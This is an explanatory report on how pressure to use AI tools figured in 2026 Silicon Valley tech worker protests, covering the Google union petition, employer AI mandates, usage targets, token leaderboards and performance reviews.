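# Pressure to use AI tools at work as a grievance in the 2026 Silicon Valley tech worker protests

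## What happened in July 2026, and who was protesting?

In July 2026, as layoffs spread through the technology industry, tech employees in the San Francisco Bay Area told the Los Angeles Times that they were under mounting pressure to use AI tools at work. Two protests with different organisers and different demands took place in the region that month. On 11 July a campaign called Stop the AI Race marched to the San Francisco offices of the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. On 16 July Google employees rallied at their company's headquarters in Mountain View. Neither group formally asked for an end to required AI use.

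CBS News' *Bay Area tech workers feeling the strain amid mounting layoffs* reported more than 92,000 job cuts across the tech industry between January and April 2026, citing the tracking site Layoffs.fyi. Employees were being told to use more AI at a time when people who lost a job could not count on finding another. In March, Wong's *Hundreds of applications, no jobs and AI replacements* described Joseph Tinner, a former product instructor at the software company Workday, who had been looking for work for almost a year.

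### AI tools, coding agents and AI mandates

The AI tools that tech workers encounter at work are mostly chat assistants and coding agents. A chat assistant answers typed questions, drafts messages and summarises documents, and people in any department can use one. A coding agent works more independently, writing, running and correcting software over many steps from a written request. For example, an engineer might describe a fault in a payment page. The agent searches the company's code for the likely cause, edits the code, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. The engineer then checks the result. Software engineers have a particular reason to be uneasy about coding agents, which do a good part of the work their employers hired them to do.

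An AI mandate is an employer's instruction or firm expectation that staff use AI tools in their work. Some employers make it a written rule. Others have no rule, but managers bring up AI use in performance reviews or set targets for it, so employees who don't use the tools risk a lower rating. By the spring of 2026, Bay Area tech firms expected most of their employees, in sales as well as engineering, to use AI regularly, according to *AI Is Changing Tech Work*, a podcast episode from KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster. The episode is a journalist's account of the industry, not a survey, and it doesn't measure how hard any one firm pushed.

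### The march on the AI laboratories

The marchers on Saturday 11 July were protesting against the companies that build AI tools, for reasons that had little to do with office life. They met outside OpenAI's headquarters in the Mission Bay district, crossed the Fourth Street Bridge on the way to Anthropic, and also went to the office of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Hunter (2026), in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*, photographed the march for the local news site Mission Local and put the turnout in the hundreds. Robin Sloan, a novelist who attended, put the crowd in the "low hundreds", and another news report gave a figure of about 200. These figures are compatible, and the true number was probably near 200.

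The marchers wanted the heads of the laboratories to commit to a conditional pause, in which each company would stop developing more powerful models if its rivals stopped too. Stop the AI Race had made a similar demand in March, when nearly 200 people stood outside Anthropic and called on its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to commit publicly to pausing. Futurism reported that the crowd included former tech workers and researchers, as well as members of the grassroots groups Pause AI and QuitGPT. Michaël Trazzi, one of the organisers, explained to local reporters that he believed AI able to automate AI research and improve itself could cause human extinction.

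Some of the July marchers were also concerned about jobs and the environment, so their cause overlapped slightly with the workers' complaint. But people did not have to work for a tech company to join the march, and the pause the marchers proposed would have left every existing chat assistant and coding agent in use. One of their banners read "AI is not inevitable", and an engineer who resents an AI mandate might well agree. That engineer, however, is disputing with a manager how to do a job, while the marchers were disputing whether three companies should build the next generation of models at all.

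### The rally at Google

Five days later, on Thursday 16 July, employees protested against their own employer at a rally organised by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU). The union's members work for Google and other parts of Alphabet, Google's parent company, in the United States and Canada, and include temporary staff and contractors as well as full-time employees. The AWU dates from January 2021 and belongs to the Communications Workers of America, a much larger national union. Kara Silverstein, Google's director of people operations, gave the company's first public response to the union, saying that Google would "continue engaging directly with all our employees". NPR (2021) reported her statement and the reaction of Ross LaJeunesse, a former Google executive, who thought it showed that management did not understand what had happened.

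At nine in the morning, before the main rally, about 20 workers took the petition to the offices of Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, and two senior vice-presidents, Rick Osterloh and Nick Fox, according to Quartz. None of the three was there, and the workers slid copies under their doors. At the office of Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, a member of his team told them that the petition would reach him. One of the workers, Kaylee Lubick, a senior software engineer who had flown in from across the country, recalled in KALW's radio report *Google workers are demanding job security protections* (2026) that the union had emailed the executives beforehand and that the group found the lights off and the door locked. Union leaders still described their talk with Pichai's staff member as productive, according to KQED's *4,500 Google Employees Demand Job Security Amid Big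 Tech Layoffs* (2026).

The workers rallied around midday with signs, chants and speeches. KQED reported dozens of people. The Next Web's *Google workers rally at Mountain View HQ* reported roughly 100, while Quartz and ABC7's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026) reported more than 100. The crowd was small by any of these accounts, and a figure of about 100 fits most of them.

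The petition is better evidence than union membership of how widely Google's staff supported the protesters. Quartz put the union's membership at about 1,400 and Alphabet's global workforce at nearly 191,000, which makes the membership less than one per cent of the workforce. That comparison is rough, because AWU's total may include contractors, whom a company's headcount usually leaves out, and because the union recruits in only two of the many countries where Alphabet has offices. More than 4,500 workers had signed the petition, over three times the union's membership and about 2.4 per cent of the worldwide workforce. The share must be higher among staff in the US and Canada, to whom the organisers addressed it. The signatories were still a minority, but they were willing to put their names to a complaint against their employer during a run of layoffs, and some workers who agreed may have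 preferred not to sign.

The speakers talked mainly about job losses. One described a colleague who brought a four-year-old to "take your child to work day" and discovered that the job was gone. Another spoke of employees who lost their visa sponsorship, and potentially their right to stay in the country, when they were laid off. Parul Koul, a software engineer and AWU's president, contrasted the cuts with the rise in the company's market value from over $1 trillion to over $4 trillion in the same period, and rejected management's description of the cuts as difficult decisions. Nobel Barakat, another software engineer, told Business Insider that he saw colleagues working longer and longer days in the hope of avoiding a sudden bad rating.

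### How the petition grew

Koul dated the campaign to January 2023, when Google laid off 12,000 people. The grievance began then, and Lubick also said those layoffs made her give up on the goodwill of executives. The petition's forerunner was an open letter in March 2023, in which almost 1,400 employees asked Pichai to freeze hiring, seek volunteers before compulsory cuts, give laid-off staff priority for vacancies, and let people finish paid leave they had already started (Fortune, 2023). AWU held its first forums to draw up new demands in August 2024 and launched the current petition inside the company on 7 January 2025.

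The union has published most of the running totals itself. Shibu's article for Entrepreneur, *Over 1,300 Google Employees Have Signed a New Petition*, gives a further total of almost 1,500 from the weeks after the launch.

| Date | Signatures | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January 2025 | more than 400 | Launch inside Google |
| Early 2025 | almost 1,500 | First press coverage |
| 2 April 2025 | more than 2,000 | First delivery of the petition |
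| 8 October 2025 | 2,319 | Union adds a fourth demand to the text |
| February 2026 | more than 2,800 | New round of voluntary exit packages |
| April 2026 | more than 3,800 | Photo collage of supporters |
| 21 May 2026 | more than 4,000 | Union statement on layoffs at Meta |
| 16 July 2026 | more than 4,500 | Rally in Mountain View |

After the quick start, support nearly stalled, with the union gaining only about 300 names between April and October 2025. It then gained roughly 1,000 between February and April 2026. Fear of layoffs and better organising may both have contributed. Google had let go hundreds of people from its hardware, assistant and engineering teams in January, as TechSpot noted, and other companies were cutting much more deeply. The union was also campaigning harder, with events at ten offices on 12 February and a drive to collect photographs of supporters in the spring.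 The counts alone cannot separate these two effects, let alone isolate the effect of AI mandates.

### What the petitioners asked for

The letter to Pichai, which the union published on the Alphabet Workers Union's *Googlers for Job Security* page, contains four requests.

1. Google should guarantee every worker it lays off a minimum severance payment, equal to the packages it offered in January 2023.
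2. Before it lays off anyone against their will, Google should invite people to leave voluntarily, on terms at least as good as that minimum.
3. Managers should rate employees on performance alone, and nobody should give or change a rating in order to achieve a forced distribution.
4. Workers should be able to take their severance as an extension of paid garden leave, in which they stay on the payroll without working, in place of a lump sum.

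The union argued on its campaign page that severance packages had been shrinking since 2023, and that voluntary departures let people who are ready to retire or change careers go in place of colleagues who want to stay. The request about leave is mainly meant to help workers on visas, who often have only a few months to find another employer after a layoff. More time on the payroll gives them longer to look. The Alphabet Workers Union announced that request on 9 September 2025 and added it to the letter a month later as a fourth demand. The 2,319 people who had signed by then, about half of the July total, had signed a version with three demands, so they endorsed the fourth only if they signed again.

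News reports conflict on the third demand, which concerns GRAD (Googler Reviews and Development), Google's system for grading staff. KQED, relying on Meghan Day, a senior software engineer who spoke at the rally, reported that the workers wanted to end GRAD itself. The union's own text has the heading "No GRAD quotas" and discusses forced distribution, a rule under which a set share of staff must receive each grade however well they all perform. ABC7, Quartz and The Next Web also described the demand in that narrower way. The written petition confirms the narrower version, since its signatories asked Google to drop the quotas but not the review system. Google has denied having any distribution requirement, as Shibu reported when the petition was new.

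### Where the complaint about AI came in

The letter to Pichai does not mention AI. Its signatories were concerned about repeated layoffs, the company's failure to explain them while its finances were strong, and a rating system that they thought ignored individual merit. Even if Google had granted all four of their requests on 16 July, its managers could have continued to require staff to use coding agents.

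Part of the explanation may be the letter's age. Union members drew up its main points in late 2024, and a petition is awkward to rewrite once thousands of people have signed it. But the union did revise it in October 2025, adding a demand about severance. From at least that point, its organisers evidently preferred to bargain over what happens to people who lose their jobs. The Next Web similarly described the rally's appeal to colleagues as less about resisting AI than about who bears its costs.

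The union did discuss AI at work when it responded to layoffs at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Meta laid off about 8,000 people on 20 May 2026, and the next day AWU's elected executive board wrote that the whole industry was changing under "the corporate push to adopt new AI tools" (Alphabet Workers Union, 2026). The board said tech workers were anxious and afraid as they saw companies cut staff, both because the companies expected AI to replace workers and because they needed the money for AI investment. It ended by asking Google employees to sign the job security petition. The board therefore responded to these fears by seeking severance guarantees and an end to rating quotas, and it did not ask for any limit on the tools.

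Of the four demands, the one on quotas is the most closely related to the daily pressure to use AI. If a manager counts AI use towards ratings, and only a fixed share of the team can receive a good one, each employee has a reason to use the tools at least as much as their colleagues do, whether or not the tools help. Koul complained at the rally that employees "might be pit against" each other, which describes this kind of competition, though in the reported remarks she did not connect it with AI.

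The evidence of complaints about AI mandates themselves comes from what workers told reporters, including those at the Los Angeles Times in July. Earlier in the year, Amazon employees told The Guardian about pressure to use AI while the company was laying off 30,000 people in four months, close to a tenth of its corporate workforce. They asked for anonymity because they feared for their careers. An Amazon spokesperson, Montana MacLachlan, replied that experiences differ but that the vast majority of teams were getting a lot of value from the tools. These interviews are good evidence that some workers feel the pressure and of what it is like, but they cannot show how many do, because reporters do not choose their sources at random and satisfied employees have little reason to contact a newspaper.

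Staff at companies other than Google were also organising. Before the May layoffs, Meta employees had protested over software that tracked their mouse movements, and a petition there had gathered more than 1,600 signatures by June. A Tech Policy Press survey that month also covered a union vote at Google DeepMind and an open letter at Oracle. It reported that tech workers who had protested about social issues in the 2010s met with silence or retaliation, and that from about 2019 more of them turned to pay, working conditions and unions. Even so, union membership remained unusual among Silicon Valley's office staff. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (October 2026) cited AI and the conduct of ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency, as new reasons for them to join.

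## What did employers tell staff about using AI, and why?

The pressure that Bay Area workers described in July 2026 had built up over more than a year. In spring 2025, a few technology chief executives told all their staff that using AI was now part of the job. By early 2026, Silicon Valley's largest employers had adopted similar expectations, and some had set numerical targets. Later that year, some companies began to doubt whether they should be asking for more AI use, while others kept demanding it.

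### From suggestion to expectation

The best known of the early memos came from Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify. He sent it to staff on 20 March 2025 and posted it on X on 7 April because he believed someone was about to leak it, according to BetaKit's *Shopify CEO Tobi Lütke tells employees to prove AI can’t do the*. "Using AI effectively is now a fundamental expectation of everyone at Shopify," he wrote. He had earlier invited employees to "tinker" with AI, but now thought the invitation had been "too much of a suggestion". He told staff they were "welcome to try" to opt out, but that he could not see it working (Willison, 2025). Shopify would also add questions about AI use to its performance and peer reviews.

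Luis von Ahn, chief executive of the language-learning company Duolingo, similarly announced on 28 April 2025 that the company would be "AI-first". Willison (2025) published an extract in which von Ahn told staff that Duolingo would look for AI use when hiring, evaluate it in performance reviews and gradually stop using contractors for "work that AI can handle". Some long-standing users deleted the app in protest. That summer, von Ahn said in his defence that Duolingo had never laid off a full-time employee and that the objections had come from onlookers, not staff (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026, however, he told a podcast that employees had begun to ask whether he wanted them to use AI for its own sake, and that Duolingo had stopped evaluating AI use in reviews. He said AI could often help, "But if it can't, I'm not going to force you to do that" (Munis, 2026).

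In June 2025, Julia Liuson, president of Microsoft's developer division, emailed managers that "using AI is no longer optional" and was "core to every role and every level". Business Insider saw the email, and UNLEASH's *‘AI is no longer optional’ at Microsoft* (2025) quotes her instruction that managers should include AI use in their "holistic reflections on an individual's performance and impact". *‘No Longer Optional’* (Davis, 2025) reports that Microsoft was also considering formal metrics. Liuson ran only one division, so her email is stronger evidence of what its managers had to value than of a company-wide rule, although news outlets presented it as Microsoft's policy.

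Google moved more gradually. KSL's *Google says 90% of tech workers are now using AI at work* reported that Ryan Salva, who oversees Google's coding tools, told CNN in 2025 that AI was "unavoidable" in the daily work of a Google engineer. Yet a company spokesperson denied that Google was considering AI use in performance reviews, according to Entrepreneur's *Google Reportedly Told Its Staff to Use AI More*. By February 2026 Google was taking AI use into account in reviews of some software engineers, according to a Wall Street Journal article summarised in Slashdot's *Tech Firms Aren't Just Encouraging Their Workers To Use AI* (2026). Managers had also begun telling some staff in sales, strategy and other non-technical jobs to use AI in their daily work, four employees told Business Insider. Some of their colleagues had heard that their AI use would affect their reviews later in the year,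 according to People Matters' *Google increases pressure on employees to adopt AI*, which described the Business Insider report.

The Journal reported that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce had gone beyond encouraging staff to use AI and were tracking how many did. *Google, Meta, Amazon* (Barth, 2026) noted that some employers were also turning away applicants who could not show they were fluent in AI. In June, Dan Freedman, a Google software engineer for 14 years and a member of the Alphabet Workers Union, told Bansal (2026), in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push*, that he felt caught in a vice, with orders to "do more work and use this thing that doesn't work to do that work". He said Google's engineers had once prided themselves on careful, deliberate work, but its leaders were now telling them to "ship it now".

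Some employers were reconsidering by the middle of 2026. On 31 July, The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026) reported that companies were changing their incentives to use AI as they began to feel the cost. In late November, Cawley's *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks* (2026) reported a warning from Anthropic, which itself sells coding agents, that leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched. But the retreat was far from general. Earlier that month, the Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026), found workplaces that required staff to log a certain amount of time on AI platforms or use a specific number of tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies count and bill use.

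### Tools, targets and hiring rules

A general expectation such as Lütke's or Liuson's leaves employees to guess how much AI use is enough. Many employers were more specific. They chose the tool, made training compulsory, set a numerical target, or refused to let a team hire until it had tried doing the work with AI.

Amazon chose its own coding agent, Kiro, which it released in July 2025. In a memo that November it told engineers, "we do not plan to support additional third party, AI development tools", according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). Engineers could keep using the outside tools that Amazon already supported, but it restricted their use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This was awkward for some of them because Amazon's cloud business offers Claude Code to customers. One employee wrote that customers would ask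 why they should trust a tool that Amazon had not approved for its own staff. Amazon relented in 2026 and gave its engineers access to both Claude Code and OpenAI's rival product, Codex. Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi* reported the change and a spokesperson's statement that teams still mainly used Kiro and that 83 per cent of engineers were using it.

Google had a similar rule. Megan Kacholia, a vice-president of engineering, told software engineers to write code only with the company's own AI tools and to seek approval before using outside ones for other work, The American Bazaar reported. The rule alone does not oblige anyone to use AI, but combined with an expectation that every engineer will, it amounts to a requirement to use one particular product. Google was less strict about training. It had an internal site, "AI Savvy Google", with courses and toolkits, and its engineering educators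 worked with Google DeepMind on a course about building with Gemini, its main AI model, according to Slashdot. The Washington Post, by contrast, found that some employers made AI training sessions mandatory.

Meta set the most detailed numerical targets. In the division responsible for Facebook, WhatsApp and Messenger, it wanted 65 per cent of engineers to write more than 75 per cent of their code with AI in the first half of 2026, according to People Matters, which cited documents seen by Business Insider. If all the engineers wrote equal amounts of code, meeting this target would mean writing at least about 49 per cent of the division's code with AI (0.65 × 0.75). A machine learning division aimed for 50 to 80 per cent AI-assisted code in February. Meta also wanted 80 per cent of mid-level and senior engineers to adopt AI tools. Briefly's *Meta is pushing employees to use AI* quotes a senior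 engineering manager in the machine learning division who wrote, "We are not tracking this via metrics." This suggests that at least some of the figures were goals for a group rather than quotas for each person.

Other targets set how often staff should use AI. Amazon wanted 80 per cent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, according to a Financial Times finding repeated in TelecomLive's *Amazon wants 80% of its developers to use AI for coding*. Some Google sales teams had weekly quotas for internal tools that record calls and take notes, according to employees cited in Particle.news' *Big Tech Starts Scoring Staff on AI Use*. At Meta, Maher Saba, a vice-president for applied AI engineering, sent a memo, seen by The Information, asking engineers across the company to make at least one code change a week with MetaCode, its in-house coding agent. That is a light demand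 for an engineer who already uses a coding agent every day, but Google's sales quotas applied to people whose jobs had little to do with AI before.

The hiring rules put the burden of proof on managers. At Shopify, a team that wanted more people or resources first had to show why it could not do the work with AI, and Lütke suggested that managers imagine how their area would look with AI agents already on the team. Duolingo would approve new posts only where a team could not automate more of its work. Such rules do not require individual employees to use AI, but they affect them indirectly, because a team whose request is refused must do the extra work with the people it has. Both companies have their headquarters outside California. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned staff in 2025 that the corporate workforce would shrink as AI agents took on more work, but this was a forecast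 rather than a hiring rule.

| Employer | Headquarters | What it asked for | Staff covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopify | Canada | AI use as a baseline; a case against using AI before any new hire | Everyone |
| Duolingo | Pittsburgh | AI use in hiring and, until it backtracked, in reviews; automation before new posts | Everyone |
| Microsoft | Washington state | AI use as "no longer optional" | Staff whose managers received Liuson's email |
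| Google | Bay Area | In-house tools for writing code | Software engineers |
| Google | Bay Area | AI in daily work | Engineers, then some sales, strategy and other staff |
| Meta | Bay Area | Targets for AI-assisted code and tool adoption; a weekly change with MetaCode | Engineers |
| Amazon | Washington state | Weekly AI use by 80 per cent; preference for Kiro | Developers |

Google, Meta and the Redwood City software company Box have their headquarters in the Bay Area, and Amazon and Microsoft employ people there too. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *No AI, no job* (2025) listed Box with Shopify and Duolingo among employers that expected staff to use AI. Engineers received the most exact instructions, probably because coding agents were the most developed tools and because a company can count code. But Vishal Shah, who ran Meta's metaverse products, told product managers and designers as well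 as engineers to build prototypes and fix bugs with AI. He wanted everyone to work five times faster and to "make AI a habit, not a novelty", according to 404 Media's *Meta Tells Workers Building Metaverse to Use AI to ‘Go 5x Faster’*.

### The employers' reasons

Executives defended their demands first of all as a response to competition. The Hans India's *Google Pushes Employees to Adopt AI or Risk Falling Behind* reported that Sundar Pichai told a company-wide meeting in 2025, "We are competing with other companies in the world," and argued that firms would have to become more efficient through AI to keep up. Lütke applied the same reasoning to individuals. Shopify was growing by 20 to 40 per cent a year, he wrote, so each person had to improve at least as fast "just to re-qualify" (Workplace Journal, *Shopify CEO calls for reflexive AI use as "baseline expectation"*, 2025). Von Ahn compared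 AI with Duolingo's successful early bet on mobile phones, and estimated that without AI the company would need decades to produce enough teaching material for its learners. He would accept occasional drops in quality: "We'd rather move with urgency than risk missing the moment" (TMTPost, *Duolingo CEO Outlines How AI Will Reshape Hiring, Reviews, and Staffing*, 2025).

If rivals can build products much faster with AI, a company that waits for every employee to accept the tools may lose its customers, and its staff will then be worse off than under any mandate. But this argument depends on the tools delivering that speed. Pichai cited Google's own estimate that engineers' weekly productive hours had risen 10 per cent since it introduced its AI tools, which is much smaller than the fivefold gain Shah wanted at Meta.

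Competition explains why a company would want its staff to use AI, but not why it would require them to. Lütke's reason was that AI is an "unobvious skill", and he thought many people gave up when their first prompt did not produce what they wanted. He wrote that the skill "needs to be carefully learned by… using it a lot" (quoted in The American Bazaar, 2025). If he is right, employees' early dislike of a tool is poor evidence of its value to them, and people will drop it too soon if their employer leaves the choice open.

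An experiment at a large online education company in China gives this view some support. The company had an AI tool that helped sales staff match prospective students with teachers for trial classes, but the staff underused it. The researchers had the company make the tool compulsory temporarily, mainly to test fairly how well it worked. When the requirement ended, staff kept using the tool by choice. Professor Cao, one of the researchers, told CUHK Business School that the team had not expected this. The team's article for Imperial College London, *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI*, argues that compulsion can help people see a tool's benefits and learn to use it well. The result does not transfer easily to Silicon Valley. The Chinese tool made one kind of recommendation, in a job where a sale shows whether the recommendation was good, and the requirement was temporary.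 A coding agent does far more varied work, and the mandates at Google and Meta had no announced end.

Research co-authored by Arvind Karunakaran, who studies management at Stanford University, was less favourable to lasting mandates. It found that compulsory AI tools sometimes raised productivity in the short term, but over time employees tended to feel devalued and lose interest, and then did the minimum needed to comply. He told the Washington Post that employers should encourage people to experiment and share what works, and should present AI as a way to widen their skills. The two findings are compatible, since a month of compulsory practice may well help people past a bad first impression even if a permanent quota wears them down.

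Some employers had another reason to want their engineers to use AI, because they sell AI tools themselves. Amazon told its engineers that they played "a critical role shaping these products" and that it used their feedback to improve them. Meta was trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in coding, and Saba encouraged engineers to fix MetaCode's mistakes and submit the corrections. He said this had already improved the coding ability of Meta's latest model, Muse Spark 1.1, and the company planned to use the corrections to train the next one. This is a sound business reason, since few outside testers could match thousands of professional engineers working on real code. But because the employer gains when engineers correct the tool's mistakes, it can have good reason to require a tool that slows some of them down, which is close to what Freedman was complaining about at Google.

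Cost is a more ambiguous motive. Companies that have paid for AI tools, or built them, get no return if staff don't use them, and an adoption target is a simple way to prevent that. Lütke and von Ahn wrote about growth, customers and learners in their memos and did not make this argument. But employers pay for many AI tools according to use, so each additional token costs money whether or not it produces anything. As Karunakaran put it, "You can consume a lot of tokens without creating a lot of value." The companies that changed their incentives in the summer of 2026 had apparently reached the same conclusion from their bills.

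Employers also told staff that learning AI skills was in their own interest. Lütke described learning to use AI as both an opportunity and a requirement, and warned that "stagnation is slow-motion failure". His warning carried some weight in the 2026 job market, where recruiters were asking for AI skills, according to *AI, layoffs and the worsening job market for California tech workers*. An engineer who refused on principle to learn the tools might therefore miss out on their next job. The argument is strongest for general skills, such as giving a coding agent clear instructions and checking its output. It is weaker for skills specific to an in-house product like MetaCode, which an engineer no longer uses after changing employers.

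### Workers who welcome the tools

Many tech workers agreed with their employers about AI. Segal and Rachitsky (2026) surveyed tech workers for *How tech workers are feeling in 2026*, published in the same month as the protests. Asked how working with AI had changed the way they saw themselves as professionals, 49 per cent chose "amplified", meaning that they could do more and do it better, while only 19 per cent felt destabilised or diminished. Sixty-four per cent said they were excited about AI in their work. One senior product manager wrote, "Product has become fun again!" and compared the work to being in an amusement park.

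In the same survey, Segal and Rachitsky sorted respondents by the emotions they reported. One group, 12 per cent of the total, had all ticked "resentful—I feel pressured to use AI". A director of product in this group complained of hearing "Use AI or you will lose your job" and then seeing people fired anyway. The true share who felt pressured may be higher, because people in other groups could have ticked the same box. The survey appeared in a newsletter about product development and careers, whose readers may be keener on new tools than the average engineer. About 77 per cent of respondents reported at least one positive and one negative emotion about AI.

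Snap, the company behind Snapchat, laid off Kira Martins from her job managing digital assets in April 2026. In announcing the cuts, the company mentioned that employees were using AI to reduce repetitive work. Martins still regarded AI as a tool that people have to direct and check. "In tech, you want to be a first adopter," she said, because anyone who moves slowly can easily become irrelevant. Although she no longer had a job to protect, her view is close to Lütke's.

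### How common were AI mandates?

Survey results on what employers told staff about using AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *1 in 4 Workers Secretly Avoid AI at Work (2026 Survey)* (2026), the website Omni Calculator asked employed US adults about their workplace's general stance on using AI for their job. It ran the survey between 8 and 15 June 2026 and kept 918 responses, from a sample balanced to match the census. About 37 people, or 4 per cent, chose "Required: I am told I must use it". Another 26 per cent said that leaders strongly encouraged AI but did not require it, 56 per cent said that their workplace allowed it but nobody pushed it, and 4 per cent said that it was banned. Founder Reports' *AI in the Workplace Statistics for 2026* (2026) gives similar figures from 2,078 US workers, of whom 6 per cent had to use AI and 2 per cent were forbidden to.

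When Omni Calculator asked the same people about tools, about 22 per cent said their employer had official AI tools that it expected them to use, over five times as many as reported a requirement. Most of the difference probably comes from workplaces where managers expect AI use but have never written a rule. If these expectations count as mandates, between 4 and 30 per cent of US workers are under one, and 22 per cent is a reasonable estimate. The expectation did not fall only on junior staff, since 36 per cent of senior leaders had such tools, compared with 19 per cent of employees who manage nobody.

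Omni Calculator also asked people across the whole economy how they felt when their employer expected them to use AI. The question did not apply to 38 per cent. Of the rest, about half felt curious, relieved or energised, just under a third were indifferent, and about a fifth felt anxious, resentful or exhausted.

Silicon Valley differs from the workforce that Omni Calculator surveyed. Only 14 per cent of its respondents, about 130 people, worked in technology or software, and they could have worked anywhere in the country. Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) reported a Gallup poll in which 52 per cent of US workers used AI in their jobs in the second quarter of 2026, and 47 per cent said their organisation had adopted it. Google's research put use among tech workers at 90 per cent in 2025. These figures measure use and adoption, not mandates, but they fit the broad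 expectation that KQED described at Bay Area tech firms.

Company statements do not always make clear whether an employer required AI use. Shopify clearly did. Duolingo did in 2025, but by April 2026 had gone back to encouraging it. The marketing software company Omnisend offered raises of 2 to 4 per cent to outstanding AI users, so staff could decline to use AI but would miss the chance of a raise. Amazon is the hardest to classify. Its spokesperson Montana MacLachlan denied that it mandates AI tools, and its target of 80 per cent of developers using AI each week allows one in five to abstain. However, developers whose managers are trying to reach that target may find it hard to distinguish from a mandate.

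## How was AI use measured and enforced?

Amazon's target of 80 per cent weekly use depended on knowing which developers were using AI. By 2026 several of the largest tech employers tracked each engineer's AI use, and some had begun to consider it when setting ratings and bonuses. Public accounts of people losing their jobs for not using AI are much rarer, and the clearest comes from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange.

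### What employers counted

Employees usually reach AI tools through a company account, which lets the employer see who logged in, how often and at what cost. The most detailed measure is the token count. OpenAI estimates that a token is about four characters of text and that a prompt of one or two sentences is about 30 tokens (Munis, 2026, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*). In April 2026, the cheapest version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million tokens, so a short question cost almost nothing. A coding agent uses far more tokens because each step adds to the count, and an engineer who keeps several agents running all day can use billions in a month.

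| Usage metric | What the employer counts | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ins or weekly use | Whether someone opened the tool | How much work they did with it, and whether it helped |
| Tokens | Text that the model reads and writes | Whether anyone needed or used the result |
| Spending | Tokens multiplied by their price | The same, and it also rises when someone picks a dearer model |
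| Share of code written by AI | The proportion of an engineer's code that came from an agent | Whether the code was correct, and how long colleagues spent checking it |
| Code changes | How many changes an engineer submits | Their size, difficulty and quality |

All of these metrics record activity, but employers want results. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, published a memo in which Amazon's senior engineers explained to their colleagues why activity is measured instead. Results, they wrote, "can be time delayed, difficult to measure, and hard to isolate from other trends". An engineer might spend months preventing a failure, and customers would notice nothing. A manager who needs a figure by the end of the quarter will find tokens easier to count. The engineers also called the metrics "deeply flawed".

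In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely compared token counts with the software industry's old habit of counting the lines of code each programmer wrote, which anyone could inflate with repetitive or throwaway code. Farhan Thawar, head of engineering at Shopify, told him that total spending was less informative than the price of each person's tokens. Thawar found that the engineers with the most expensive tokens were doing in-depth work that he wanted to learn about.

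### Who could see the figures

A Salesforce engineer described two tracking tools to Gergely. One ran on the engineer's own computer, updated every 15 minutes and showed their AI spending beside the minimum the company expected. In one week in spring 2026, the minimum was $100 for Claude Code and $70 for Cursor, another coding tool. The second tracking tool let staff look up what any colleague had spent. Salesforce also had monthly limits of $250 and $170, but engineers could exceed them by pressing a button, and some departments had just removed them.

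Microsoft had dashboards that tracked AI use, tokens and the share of code written by AI, and from January 2026 it also had a list of its heaviest token users. Some of its most senior engineers ranked in the top five, although people at that level had generally written little code before, and vice-presidents who spent most of the day in meetings ranked in the top 20. AI may have let these people build things again, but their rankings also suggest that token counts are a poor guide to who does the most engineering.

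The best-known leaderboard was at Meta. An employee built it from company data and called it "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's model Claude. It ranked the top 250 token users among more than 85,000 staff and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". In 30 days employees used over 60 trillion tokens, an average of about 700 million each. The top user used 281 billion, roughly 400 times the average. Munis calculated that this person's use could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million.

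The leaderboard disappeared within two days of a report about it in The Information on 6 April. Its creator said it was removed because its data had been shared outside the company. Meta said that the employee had acted alone and that it had not asked for the removal. Meta continued to measure engineers' token use on a separate, official dashboard.

Smaller employers also measured AI use. At the cybersecurity company Mimecast, AI agents sent managers regular reports on each employee's AI use and token efficiency (Stoller, *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*, December 2026).

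### Reviews, bonuses and promotion

Meta went furthest in making AI part of formal reviews. In November 2025 Janelle Gale, its head of people, told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation from 2026. Meta would not count it in 2025 reviews but encouraged employees to record their achievements with AI in their self-assessments, according to The Daily Star's *Meta to measure employee performance by 'AI impact'* (2025). HR Grapevine's *Meta links employee AI usage to performance reviews & rewards* (2026) reports that leaders tied ratings and incentives to evidence of output achieved with AI at a company-wide meeting in January.

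The bonuses at stake in Meta's reviews rose at the same time. Mediaweek's *Meta revamps reviews with bigger bonuses for top staff* (2026) reported that Meta's new review programme, Checkpoint, would have four ratings from mid-year, each with its own bonus multiplier. Meta also planned two reviews and two bonus payments a year, according to Fortune (2026), and offered its highest performers bonuses of more than 200 per cent.

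Impact is a better criterion than a token count, because an employee has to show a result that worked. But at Meta the result also had to come from AI. An engineer who wrote excellent code by hand could still earn credit for it, but had no AI-driven impact to report.

By early 2026, Google had also begun to consider AI use in some reviews. Entrepreneur repeated a Google salesperson's August 2025 remark that ratings still depended mostly on sales figures, though the company rewarded people who developed AI methods that colleagues could adopt. Some teams later wrote the expectation of AI use into employees' role profiles, People Matters reported, and one worker understood that senior staff had to show greater fluency than junior staff.

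At Amazon, the link between AI use and performance reviews was less clear. The company told employees that their token counts would not affect their reviews, but several suspected that managers were looking anyway, and one described "so much pressure" to use the tools (Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times). The October memo said it was appropriate to use the metrics, "with care and judgement", when engineers thought about their careers. Tilo (2026) pointed out that the memo did not say whether the figures entered formal reviews or promotion decisions.

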